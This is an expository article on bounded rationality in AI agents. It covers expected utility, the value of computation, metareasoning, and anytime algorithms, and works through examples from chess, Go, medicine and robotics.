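# Bounded computation as an approximation to rational choice in AI agents

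## The ideal of rational choice and why machines cannot compute it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the outcomes of its actions are uncertain. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a chess program or a language model that books flights. The standard answer is that the agent should take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that always did this, as if computing the answer took no time, would have perfect rationality.

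Real agents fall short of this ideal except in very simple settings, because computing takes time and memory, and they have limited amounts of both. Bounded rationality is the study of how such agents choose and how they should choose. Economists and psychologists first took it up to describe people. In artificial intelligence (AI) it is also a design problem, because someone has to decide how a machine with a given processor and deadline should allocate its computation.

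### Expected utility and its formula

AI researcher Steve Omohundro's *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013) illustrates expected utility with Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Each interception uses two missiles that cost $50,000 apiece. Many of the incoming rockets cost a few hundred dollars and are so inaccurate that they land in open fields. Assume that interceptions always work and that dollars are a fair measure of what matters. Suppose the control system estimates that a rocket has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 million of damage and will otherwise do none. The expected damage is $10,000 and the interception costs $100,000, so the system should not intercept. If the chance were one in fifty, the expected damage would be $200,000 and the system should intercept.

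The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the usual justification for averaging over possible outcomes rather than planning for the worst case. The argument goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 and starts from three conditions on an agent's preferences among gambles. First, the agent can compare any two gambles, and its comparisons never run in a circle. Second, if it ranks one gamble above a second and the second above a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to it as the middle one. Third, its preference between two gambles stays the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. An agent that meets all three conditions ranks gambles exactly as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem is about which preferences are consistent with one another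 and does not cover how an agent works out what it prefers.

Most agents face a run of decisions, and for these the theory needs a little more apparatus. Take an agent that operates for $N$ steps. At each step $t$ it receives a percept $S_t$, meaning everything its sensors deliver at that moment, and responds with an action $A_t$. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might have behind it. The agent starts out with a utility function $U(S_1,\ldots,S_N)$, which scores every complete sequence of percepts, and a prior $P(S_1,\ldots,S_N \mid A_1,\ldots,A_N)$, which gives the probability of each sequence of percepts for each sequence of actions. Write $\sigma$ for the complete sequence of percepts and $a$ for a candidate action at step $t$. In a condensed version of Omohundro's formula, the rational action, given the history so far, is

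$$A_t^R=\operatorname{argmax}_{a}\sum_{S_{t+1},\ldots,S_N}P(\sigma\mid A_1,\ldots,A_{t-1},a,A_{t+1}^R,\ldots,A_N^R)\,U(\sigma)$$

For each candidate action $a$, the agent goes through every way the remaining percepts could turn out, multiplies the utility of each by its probability, and adds up the results. The "argmax" picks the candidate with the largest total. The superscript $R$ on the later actions means that each of them is the output of the same formula, applied to the longer history the agent will have by then. To judge the present action, the agent must therefore first work out what it would do in every situation that action could lead to.

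The formula needs no separate rule for learning. Its sum includes only continuations of the actual history, which has the same effect as updating the prior by Bayes's rule. Bayes's rule also divides by the probability of the history so far, but the formula can omit this step because it would scale every candidate's total by the same factor and not change their ranking.

### What exact computation costs

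The direct way to evaluate the formula is to lay out a tree of every possible sequence of percepts and actions. With $S$ possible percepts and $A$ possible actions at each step, the tree has $S^N A^N$ paths after $N$ steps. Scoring each $N$-step path takes roughly $N$ operations. The agent then works back from the ends of the paths, averaging over percepts and taking the maximum over actions. The whole computation takes on the order of $N S^N A^N$ operations.

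With 10 percepts, 10 actions and 10 steps, this comes to $10 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{10} = 10^{21}$ operations. A machine that does $10^{12}$ operations a second would need $10^9$ seconds, about 32 years, to choose the first action, even for an agent whose only sensor reads a single digit. An eleventh step would increase the time to about 3,500 years.

The prior can also take too much memory to store. As a plain table, the prior in the same small example needs $10^{20}$ entries, or 800 million terabytes at eight bytes each. Compact representations help, but Doyle (1998), in *Bounded Rationality*, warns that the probabilities and utilities may hold too much information even for relatively efficient representations. Some priors cannot be computed at all. One is the Solomonoff prior, which theorists favour because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis and more weight to simpler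 ones.

These counts belong to the direct method, and special structure can bring them down a long way. In a world that consists of a short line with a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right, "always go left" is perfectly rational and costs almost nothing. Chess is more typical of the problems people care about. Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, made the classic estimate, which the computer scientist Tsan-sheng Hsu (2013), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, goes through. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives $10^{120}$ variations. Shannon reckoned that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would take over $10^{90}$ years to find its first move. (He was being generous: the division gives about $10^{106}$.)

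Many of those variations pass through the same positions, so a program that stored the value of each position would rarely have to calculate the same value twice. This would save an enormous amount of time, but it would require a table with more than $10^{44}$ entries. John Tromp, in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, estimated the number of positions by sampling two million at random and testing which were legal.

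### Lacking information and lacking computation

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) points out that perfect rationality does not require omniscience, because expected utility is calculated from the agent's own beliefs. An agent that has to bet on a face-down card gives each possible card a probability and bets accordingly, and losing the bet does not make it irrational. The formula also covers when to gather more information. An action that reveals something useful has a higher expected utility, since the agent's later actions can depend on what it has seen.

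An agent can be uncertain about the billionth digit of π without missing any information, because the definition of π settles the digit and the agent just has not computed it. Expected-utility theory leaves out this kind of uncertainty, since it treats the agent as already knowing everything that follows from what it knows. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints, that the theory is a poor guide in such cases. To comply with it, a person who had to risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wanted the theory to account for the cost of thinking, but suspected, without being able to show it, that the attempt would end in paradox.

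Even keeping beliefs consistent is difficult. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, in which an agent checks 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency by going through every combination of true and false. The agent would have to check $2^{140}$ cases, or about $1.4 \times 10^{42}$. The "ultra-fast supercomputer" in the example would need 20 billion years to do this, at a rate of about $2 \times 10^{24}$ checks a second.

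Philosophers disagree about what this means for the ideal. Some keep it as a standard for real agents to approach, much as a physicist first works out how bodies move without friction. The comparison is imperfect because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, physicists later put the friction back in, whereas many philosophers who theorise about ideal agents regard their results as final.

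A machine's computation is limited mostly by time, memory and energy, of which only memory can be reused. A language model runs its network once for every token it writes, where a token is a word or a piece of one, so the number of tokens it may write before answering is a rough measure of how much thinking it may do. Designers can often trade one resource for another. A program that stores its results saves time but uses more memory, and a processor that runs more slowly can use less energy for each operation.

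### Settling for good enough, or paying for thought

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon wrote that he knew of no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity carry out the computations of the classical theory. His alternative doesn't require a full ranking of outcomes. The agent classes outcomes as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, examines its options one at a time, and takes the first one certain to have a satisfactory outcome. The threshold for "satisfactory" is the agent's aspiration level, which rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a search that keeps failing eventually ends. A year later Simon called this "satisficing".

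One of Simon's examples is a house seller who decides that $15,000 will do and accepts the first offer of at least that much. An economist will object that $25,000 is better than $16,000, yet the rule treats them the same. Part of Simon's reply is that the seller may never have both offers in hand, because they arrive one after another and the seller must answer each before the next comes. Simon shows that the best acceptance price in that case is the amount the seller could expect from refusing today and choosing optimally from tomorrow on. Suppose one offer comes each day, equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the last day. The last offer is worth $15,000 on average, so the acceptance price on the day before is $15,000. Half the time, that day brings an acceptable offer, averaging $17,500, and otherwise the seller waits for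 the last offer, worth $15,000 on average. The day is therefore worth $16,250, which is the acceptance price for the day before it, and the prices for earlier days are calculated the same way.

This calculation needs virtually complete knowledge of future offers. A seller without that knowledge starts with a high price, watches the offers that come in and adjusts the price. Simon thought that people can manage this and that it is good enough for many purposes. He tried a similar procedure on two middle-game chess positions, looking for a move that led to a clearly won position rather than for the best move. He had to examine fewer than 100 of the roughly $10^{24}$ legal variations that eight moves by each side allow.

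Satisficing lacks a general account of how good "good enough" should be, or of how hard to search. Russell and Subramanian accept that it is useful for describing real people and firms but find that it gives no general method for designing an agent. Simon saw that if an agent knew how much utility it gave up by searching longer, one could define an optimal degree of persistence. He did not pursue this idea far because he thought agents generally lack this knowledge.

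In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished the ordinary ideal, which he called type I rationality, from type II rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type II rationality settles the bet on π. If a correct digit pays $10, a blind guess is worth $1 on average and certainty is worth $10, so the agent should compute the digit when that costs less than $9 and guess when it costs more. This case is easy because the agent knows beforehand what the computation will cost and what it will gain. Usually it knows neither, so choosing the right deliberation itself requires computation.

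### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian sorted these ideas into four standards. The differences between them are easier to see in an example from chess, in which an ordinary personal computer plays human grandmasters under tournament rules, with a clock.

A perfectly rational player always acts to maximize its expected points, which includes acting in time. Russell and Subramanian say that no possible program can play this way on a machine with limited computing power.

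Calculative rationality is much weaker. A calculatively rational program eventually returns the move that would have been right when it began to think. Writing one for chess is straightforward, since it can search every line of play to the end of the game and work back. The program will choose the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long, so in a timed game it will run out of time and lose before it finishes searching. Russell and Subramanian thought that much of AI had been aiming at this standard and then looking for ways to speed up the result. They doubted that such designs were good starting points, though they admitted that they could not prove it.

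Metalevel rationality is their reading of Good's type II rationality. A chess player that is rational in this sense optimises its thinking as well as its move. Of all the sequences of positions it could examine before the time limit, it examines the one that leads to the best move. But selecting that sequence also takes time, which the definition leaves out, and is often harder than the chess problem itself. Programmers instead use substitutes that take little computation, such as a limit on how many moves ahead the program looks. These work well enough in practice, but there is no reason to think they are the best available.

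Bounded optimality applies to programs, while the other three standards apply to moves or trains of thought. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, or $2^{26}$ bits, can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number about 20 million digits long. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess. Among those, at least one has the best expected results under tournament conditions, and that program is bounded-optimal for this machine and these opponents. It may still choose a poor move in some positions that another program would handle better. The time it spends deciding what to think about counts against the same clock as the rest of its thinking. A bounded-optimal program always exists because the set of possible programs is finite, but finding it is difficult. Russell and Subramanian wrote that they were "not yet ready to announce" the best program for chess, and went on to a machine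 that sorts mail.

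## Deciding which computation is worth its cost

A chess program benefits from examining one more line of play only if what it finds leads it to a better move. A computation can therefore be treated like any other action. It uses resources, usually time, and its benefit is the expected improvement in the choice that follows. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces this idea to 1968, when J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good proposed it independently, Good as a way to control search in chess. AI researchers began to build programs based on it in the late 1980s.

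### The value of a computation

Suppose an agent must choose between action A, which is worth 10, and action B, which it estimates at 8. One more computation would show that B is worth either 14 or 2, with equal chances. If the agent acts now, it takes A and gets 10. If it computes first, half the time it will find that B is worth 14 and take B, and half the time it will find that B is worth 2 and take A. The average is 12, so computing first gains 2 on average, and the agent should do it if the computation costs less than that.

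In general, let $\mu_i$ be the agent's present estimate of the expected utility of action $i$, and $\mu_i'$ the estimate it will have after a computation $c$. If the agent acts straight after the computation, the value of the computation is

$$\text{VOC}(c)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i'\right]-\max_i \mu_i-\text{cost}(c)$$

The expectation averages over the results the computation might give. Before the cost is subtracted, the expected value is never negative, provided the agent's estimates are right on average, because the agent can always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway.

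The value of changing an estimate by a given amount depends on how the change affects the agent's choice. If the agent had put B at 2, a computation that could show it to be 8 or −4 would be worthless, because the agent would choose A either way. If B had started level with A at 10, a computation that moved its estimate by the same 6 in either direction would be worth 3. Computations about the leading action can also be valuable. With B at 8, if a computation would show A to be worth 13 or 7, the agent would switch to B if it showed 7 and average 10.5, a gain of 0.5.

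The value of a computation rises in proportion to the stakes. If every payoff in the first example were multiplied by 100, the computation would be worth 200, although it would take no longer to run. But high stakes alone do not justify more computation, because it has no value when one option is so far ahead that no result could change the choice.

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applies this reasoning to medicine. In its example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program must recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and goes untreated, her heart may stop. If she is not in failure, the ventilator may lead to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The program should recommend the ventilator when the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold.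 If treatment gains 80 units of utility for a patient in failure and loses 20 for a patient who is not, the threshold is 0.2.

To find the probability, the program has to work through a large network of medical facts, which may take longer than the patient has. Suppose it estimates that the full calculation is equally likely to give 0.1 or 0.5. If it must decide immediately, it should use the average, 0.3, and recommend the ventilator, for an expected gain of 10 over leaving her untreated. If it could finish the calculation instantly, it would recommend the ventilator at 0.5, for a gain of 30, and no treatment at 0.1, for a gain of 0, which averages 15. Horvitz and colleagues call the difference, here 5, the expected value of perfect computation. Further calculation of this probability can't be worth more than that. In their model, delay harms only a patient who really is in failure, so the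 expected harm from each minute of calculation rises with the probability of failure.

The method an agent should use also depends on how much harm delay does. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz (1987) compared two ways of estimating a probability for a patient in intensive care. One simulates the whole medical model many times and becomes very precise if left to run. The other leaves out the less important connections, so it progresses faster at first but slower later. Simulation is better while the patient is fairly stable, but the cruder method is better when the patient's oxygen level falls. If there is even less time, a stored rule that needs almost no computation may be best.

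### Looking one computation ahead

The formula above assumes that the agent acts as soon as the computation is done, but often it will compute something else first. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald therefore gave a fuller definition in 1991, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates. It defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs it and then continues optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence. This value is much harder to calculate. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald assumed that each computation their game-playing program performed would be the last. Metareasoning that makes this assumption is called myopic.

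Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, developed the method further for the board game Othello. Take a move that is not the current favourite, and let $\alpha$ be the estimated value of the favourite. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of the estimate that the other move will have after one more step of search. The expected benefit of the step is

$$\int_{\alpha}^{\infty}(x-\alpha)\,p(x)\,dx$$

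Only results above $\alpha$ add to the benefit, because only they would change the choice. In the example with A and B, $\alpha$ is 10 and the only result above it is 14, which has a probability of one half, so the benefit is again 2. The program can rule out many steps without computing the integral by checking whether any result could raise the move's value above the favourite's. It repeatedly takes the step with the highest benefit minus cost until no step's benefit exceeds its cost, and then plays the best move it has found.

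Russell tested the program against alpha-beta search, the standard method, which explores to a fixed depth and skips lines that cannot affect the result. Both programs used the same formula to judge positions. Against a search six moves deep, Russell's program won six games out of eight and examined 76,371 positions, about one-sixtieth of its opponent's 4,640,323. Against a search two moves deep, the programs won eight games each, and Russell's examined about a fifth as many positions. Russell called the results preliminary, and the six-move match had only eight games. The comparison also omits the time the program spent deciding what to examine, because it counts positions rather than seconds.

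Russell and Wefald knew that the single-step assumption does not hold in general. Suppose A is worth 10, B is estimated at 6, and the agent can run two computations, each equally likely to raise or lower B's estimate by 3. After one computation, B's estimate is 9 or 3 and the agent still prefers A, so a myopic agent values the computation at zero and stops. After two computations, B's estimate is 12 a quarter of the time. The agent then gains 2 by switching to B, so the pair of computations is worth 0.5 before costs.

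The agent need not commit to both computations in advance. If the first brings B down to 3, the second cannot help, so the agent should stop. This happens half the time, so the agent expects to run one and a half computations. Starting is worthwhile if each computation reduces utility by less than a third of a unit. If the agent had to commit to both, the limit would be a quarter of a unit.

Looking one step ahead can also lead an agent to start with the wrong computation. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) shows this with a robot that comes to a gap in the floor. The gap is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it must be certain what the gap is before it goes down or jumps.

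The robot can ask three questions. It can check whether it is indoors. A "yes" proves that the gap is a staircase, but only half of all staircases give a "yes". It can drop an object and listen for it to land. Hearing it land rules out the canyon, and not hearing it rules out the staircase. Or it can check whether there is a way around the gap, where a "yes" rules out only the canyon. With time for one question, it should check whether it is indoors, because neither of the other questions alone can make it certain what the gap is. With time for two, it should drop the object first. If it hears the object land, it should then check whether it is indoors. If it doesn't hear the object land, it should look for a way around. This plan is worth 5/12, and any plan that starts with another question is worth at most 1/3. Conitzer and Sandholm's example is about gathering information, but their model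 also covers computations.

### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

The remedy is to plan the thinking as one would plan a series of moves. Hay and colleagues set this up as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results. In a metalevel decision process, each state is a state of belief, which records the results of the computations so far. The available actions are the remaining computations and stopping. Each computation costs $c$ and leads to a new state of belief, with probabilities that follow from the present one. When the agent stops, it receives the estimated value of whichever real action then looks best. If it starts in state $s$, follows a policy $\pi$ and performs $N$ computations before stopping in state $S_N$, its expected result is

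$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[-cN+\max_i \mu_i(S_N)\right]$$

In the example with B at 6, the agent can find the best policy by working backwards. With one computation left, computing is worth $1-c$ more than stopping if B is at 9, and the agent should stop if B is at 3. With both computations left and B at 6, the first computation reduces the payoff by $c$ and has an even chance of moving B to 9, so starting is worth $0.5(1-c)-c = 0.5-1.5c$.

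Hay and colleagues proved that if a myopic agent would keep computing in a given state, the optimal agent would too. So the only mistake a myopic agent can make about when to stop is stopping too soon. They also found that stopping is optimal if a myopic agent would stop now and in every state that further computation could lead to. The case with B at 6 doesn't meet this condition, because a myopic agent would compute if it found B at 9.

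They also prove that an optimal agent's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If knowing the exact value of every action would improve the choice by 2 units, and each computation costs 0.1 units, the optimal agent will perform at most 20 computations on average.

On a particular occasion it may perform far more. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely. The agent can simulate the second action any number of times. Only the number of simulated successes minus the number of failures matters, because each success doubles the odds that the second action is the better one and each failure halves them. If each simulation uses up little enough utility, the agent should continue while this difference is −1, 0 or 1. From 0,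 two more simulations bring the difference back to 0 with probability 4/9. (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, but the probability is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3.) The agent is then back where it started, except for the utility it has used up, so if continuing was right before, it still is. A run of bad luck can therefore lead an optimal agent to use up more utility on simulations than the decision is worth, although it will eventually stop with probability one.

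The number of simulations an optimal agent runs sometimes has a firm upper limit. If one action has a known chance of success and the other's chance is equally likely beforehand to be any value from 0 to 1, the agent simulates the unknown action at most $1/(4c)-3$ times, where $c$ is the cost per simulation. When $c$ is 0.001, the limit is 247.

Hay and colleagues show that scoring each action separately and investigating the one with the highest score does not always work, because the best computation can depend on all the alternatives together. In their example, one action is worth 1.5 or −1.5 and another is worth 1.75 or 0.25, with equal chances in each case. The agent can find out either value exactly at a cost of 0.2, and it already knows the value of a third action. If that value is −2, starting with the first action is worth 0.05 more than stopping, while starting with the second is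 worth only 0.0125 more. If it is 1, starting with the second is worth 0.2 more than stopping, and starting with the first only 0.1375 more. Investigating the second action is more useful in this case because the agent can fall back on the third if the second turns out to be worth only 0.25.

### Simulated choices and the game of Go

Exact solutions soon require too much computation, so Hay and colleagues also tested approximations. Their "blinkered" policy plans any number of computations ahead but assumes they will all concern the same action. It solves the case with B at 6, where both computations are about B. It can miss gains that come from combining computations about different actions, but it is never worse than the myopic policy in expectation. It also takes much less computation than the exact solution because it needs only a separate calculation for each action.

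They compared these policies on choices among 25 actions with unknown chances of success. They scored each policy by the gap between the best action and the one it chose, plus the cost of its simulations. The blinkered policy did best across a wide range of simulation costs, with 1,000 trials at each. Lowering the cost per simulation soon stopped helping the myopic policy, because it quickly reached states where no single simulation could change its choice.

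A more practical test used Go, where programs at the time relied on Monte Carlo tree search. Such a program evaluates a move by simulating many partly random games from it and counting the wins. Most programs chose which move to simulate next with UCT, a rule from the mathematics of slot machines, or "bandits". Avoiding machines that look bad makes sense for a gambler, who loses money on them, but simulating a bad move takes no more time than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues argue that UCT therefore explores unpromising moves too little. It also doesn't specify when to stop simulating, since a gambler can keep playing indefinitely.

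Hay and colleagues modified Pachi, a strong Go program, so that it chose simulations at the current position by an upper bound on their value. They kept UCT deeper in the tree because they had no better method to propose there. The modified program stopped early when no simulation seemed worth its cost, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a 9×9 board, with 1,000 games per setting, it won up to 64% of games against the original. Its advantage was largest at about 10,000 simulations per move. With far fewer, early stopping led to poor moves, and with more, the saved simulations helped little. The researchers set the cost of a simulation by trying several values and seeing which won most often, so the program did not have to work out that cost itself.

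### The regress

Choosing which computations to run also takes time, deciding how long to spend on that choice takes more, and so on without end. Philosophers and economists call this the regress problem. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), Lin describes the difficulty as explaining why it is rational to stop at some level, as everyone does in daily life.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, took up Savage's question of whether a theory that accounted for the time and effort that thinking takes would end in paradox. In one of Lipman's examples, an agent chooses between $100 and a bet that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent knows these terms but not whether the number is prime. It could try to compute the answer, but may not know how hard that would be or whether its calculator can handle the number.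 It could buy a book of algorithms, but may not know whether the book would help. An economist who assumes that the agent picks the best way of deciding seems to assume away the limits that made the problem interesting.

Lipman's solution is to build up the agent's options in levels. The lowest level contains only the actions. The next adds every procedure that computes something about the actions before choosing one. The agent may be unsure how well these procedures work, so the level after that adds procedures for finding out, and each new level brings new uncertainty. Lipman asked whether this process ever produces a set of options that already includes every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about those options.

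An infinite sequence of levels is not enough in general. A procedure that uses a computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on, belongs to no finite level, so it becomes a new option after the whole sequence has been built. Lipman continued the construction beyond this sequence, using the transfinite numbers of set theory, and proved that it always reaches a complete set. The proof assumes a limit, which can be infinite, on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can learn about from one computation. The economist can then assume without contradiction that the agent picks whichever option seems best to it, since no further way of deciding remains to be added.

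This answers Savage's worry about paradox, but it doesn't help anyone build an agent. The proof shows that a complete set exists without showing how to construct it. Lipman also takes the agent's view of its options as given, and that view may be badly wrong. The agent acts on what it perceives, and only the economist goes through the levels.

Engineers have generally cut the regress short. Horvitz wrote in 1987 that designers would have to cap the effort spent on metareasoning, using experience or rules of thumb. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (1990), Horvitz and John Breese treated the resources used by the top level as a constant, which ends the regress there. *Defeasible Decisions*, a paper from the same period, accepts that the highest level will fall short of the optimum, and questions whether "optimal" means much when one can always extend an analysis. These solutions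 are reasonable as long as the top level uses few resources, and how few it can use depends on how hard it is to choose computations.

### How hard it is to choose computations well

Conitzer and Sandholm studied three problems that most metareasoning systems have to solve in some form. All three are NP-hard, which means they are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, a large class for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

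One problem is how an agent should divide its computing time among several tasks. For example, a newspaper company has five hours of computing time to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and knows exactly how much it would save in each city for any amount of that time. Its best plan is to spend three hours on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5 units. With six hours, it should instead spend all six on the third city, which saves 4. Finding the best division is NP-complete in general, but it becomes easy if every extra hour on a task brings a smaller gain than the hour before. Conitzer and Sandholm note that real algorithms often don't meet this condition, for example because they need a set-up phase during which nothing improves.

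Another problem is deciding which actions to evaluate. Suppose a prospecting robot can dig at one of three sites, for gold worth 5, silver worth 3 or copper worth 2, or not dig, which is worth 1. The chance of gold is one in eight, and the chances of silver and copper are one in two each. The robot has five units of time, and testing for silver takes three while each of the other tests takes two. Its best plan is to test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, because copper could no longer change its choice. If it doesn't, it should test for copper, which is worth less than gold but much more likely to be there. Finding the best first test is NP-hard even when the robot can test each site only once and every site turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

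The robot at the gap has the hardest of the three problems, which is to choose a sequence of questions to find out what situation it is in. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is PSPACE-hard. Planning against an opponent who moves at random is also PSPACE-hard, and most computer scientists believe that such problems are harder than those in NP.

A later paper, *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), concludes that optimal metareasoning is impractical even in a case where the time it needs has a polynomial bound. The paper considers an agent that can either keep planning or act, and shows that the time needed to make this choice optimally is at most polynomial in the time the planner itself takes. That can still be much longer than the planner's own time. To value more planning, the agent must predict what its planner will do, which may mean simulating the planner.

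Conitzer and Sandholm did not intend their results as an argument against metareasoning. These hardness results concern finding the exact optimum in the worst case. An agent can still benefit from choosing its computations roughly, as long as choosing takes less computation than it saves. Russell's Othello program chose this way and examined far fewer positions than its opponent.

### Working out the control in advance

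Much of the work of choosing computations can be done before the agent has to decide anything. Russell and Subramanian credit Russell and Wefald with a general method for precompiling parts of metareasoning, so that a program can quickly estimate the effect of a computation. The Othello program relied on this method and looked up many of the quantities it needed in tables prepared beforehand. Russell used statistics from the game to describe how much a position's value tends to change when the program looks further ahead. Horvitz also suggested storing ready-made advice for situations that are common, important or urgent. Such preparation works best when the designer can foresee the situations.

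An agent can also learn which computations to perform by practising on many problems, with training that rewards good decisions and penalises each computation. Before subtracting this penalty, the value of a computation is at least its myopic value and at most the value of perfect information, both of which are easier to calculate. *Learning to select computations* describes a way to learn a policy for metalevel decision processes, and *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) uses such processes to discover planning strategies that people can understand.

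Learning and precomputation shift work to a time when computing resources are less scarce and let many later decisions use the results, but the problem remains just as hard to solve exactly. This is worthwhile if the agent will face many decisions like those it trained on. If it faces unfamiliar ones, its learned estimates of what is worth computing may be wrong, and it may need to spend more time deciding what to compute.

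Researchers now apply the same ideas to language models. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) measures, at points within a model's reasoning, the value of continuing rather than stopping. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent that explicitly decided what work to do next did better than direct control in every matched comparison at the main budgets, across four benchmarks and three frontier models.

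## When to stop thinking and how to divide a budget

Choosing computations one at a time gives an agent fine control over its thinking, but estimating the value of each one takes effort. Many agents instead run ready-made algorithms whose steps they do not choose, so they only have to decide how long to run them. This decision takes much less information, because the agent only needs to know how good the algorithm's answer is likely to be after each length of time and how much utility it loses by waiting.

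### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, describe a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects come out from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot has to identify and handle each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to identify the object correctly. When several objects arrive together or the belt speeds up, it has less time for each. A program that always takes two seconds would not finish in time for an object that allowed only one, and could not use any extra time to improve its accuracy.

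Dean and Boddy wanted algorithms that the robot could pause and resume with little overhead, that would have an answer ready whenever it stopped them, and whose answers would improve with time in a regular way. They called these anytime algorithms. Many familiar methods qualify. For example, a chess program can search one move deep, then two, then three, and play the best move from the last search it finished. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) notes that such methods suit problems where computing the optimal answer is infeasible or uneconomical.

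An algorithm's performance profile gives the expected quality of its answer as a function of the time it has run. A designer can estimate the profile by running the algorithm on many sample problems and averaging the results. Dean and Boddy sorted profiles by shape. Some algorithms produce nothing until they finish. Some improve at a steady rate, either indefinitely or up to a ceiling. Others have diminishing returns, meaning each extra second brings no more improvement than the one before.

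A simple profile with diminishing returns is $q(t)=1-e^{-t/2}$, where $t$ is in seconds and a perfect answer scores 1. Quality reaches 39% after one second, 63% after two, 86% after four and 99% after ten. Each second removes about 39% of the remaining shortfall.

### When to stop

Suppose a perfect answer is worth 100 and every second of thinking costs 5. After $t$ seconds the agent's net result is

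$$100\left(1-e^{-t/2}\right)-5t$$

The agent should keep thinking as long as the answer gains value faster than delay reduces it. The answer's value rises at a rate of $50e^{-t/2}$ per second, which starts at 50 and falls steadily. Delay subtracts 5 per second, so the agent should stop when $50e^{-t/2}=5$, which happens at $t=2\ln 10$, or about 4.6 seconds. The answer is then worth 90, and subtracting 23 for the delay leaves 67. Waiting for 99% quality would take 9.2 seconds and leave only 53.

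If the task were worth 200, the agent should stop after about 6 seconds, with 95% of the value. Every further doubling adds the same 1.4 seconds, so a task worth 1,600 deserves only about 10 seconds. A task worth less than 10 deserves none, because even the first moment of thinking would cost more than it brought. For a task worth $V$, a cost of $c$ per second and a profile $1-e^{-t/\tau}$, the best stopping time is

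$$t^*=\tau\ln\frac{V}{\tau c}$$

whenever this is positive.

Under this rule, the agent keeps running only while the value of computation is positive for one more moment. The rule is myopic, but this does no harm when returns are diminishing, because if the next moment of computation isn't worthwhile, no later one will be either.

The loss from thinking longer can be measured in time instead of money. Dean and Boddy consider a robot whose only goal is to finish as early as possible, so it should minimize the sum of its thinking time and the time its action takes. If it is planning a route, another second of planning is worthwhile only if it shortens the journey by more than a second.

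### Algorithms that need to know their time in advance

*Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) distinguished two kinds of anytime algorithm. An interruptible algorithm has an answer whenever the agent stops it. A contract algorithm takes its running time as an input and may have no useful answer before that time is up. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014) gives the example of methods that fill in a large table, which may be useless until the important entries are complete. Contract algorithms tend to be easier to build, and it is easier to prove how well they perform. But an agent cannot always set the running time in advance. A program that trades shares, for example, may have to decide the instant a price changes, which could happen at any moment.

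An agent can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly, doubling the time budget each time, and keeping the answer from the longest finished run. Runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds end at 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. An interruption is worst just before a run ends. Just before 15 seconds, the longest finished run is the 4-second run, so the agent has used 3.75 times as much time as that run took. Of those 15 seconds, 8 went to the unfinished run and 3 to the 1- and 2-second runs, whose answers had already been replaced.

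In general, the run of $2^k$ seconds ends at $2^{k+1}-1$ seconds. Just before that, the longest finished run is $2^{k-1}$ seconds, and the ratio is

$$\frac{2^{k+1}-1}{2^{k-1}}=4-\frac{1}{2^{k-1}}<4$$

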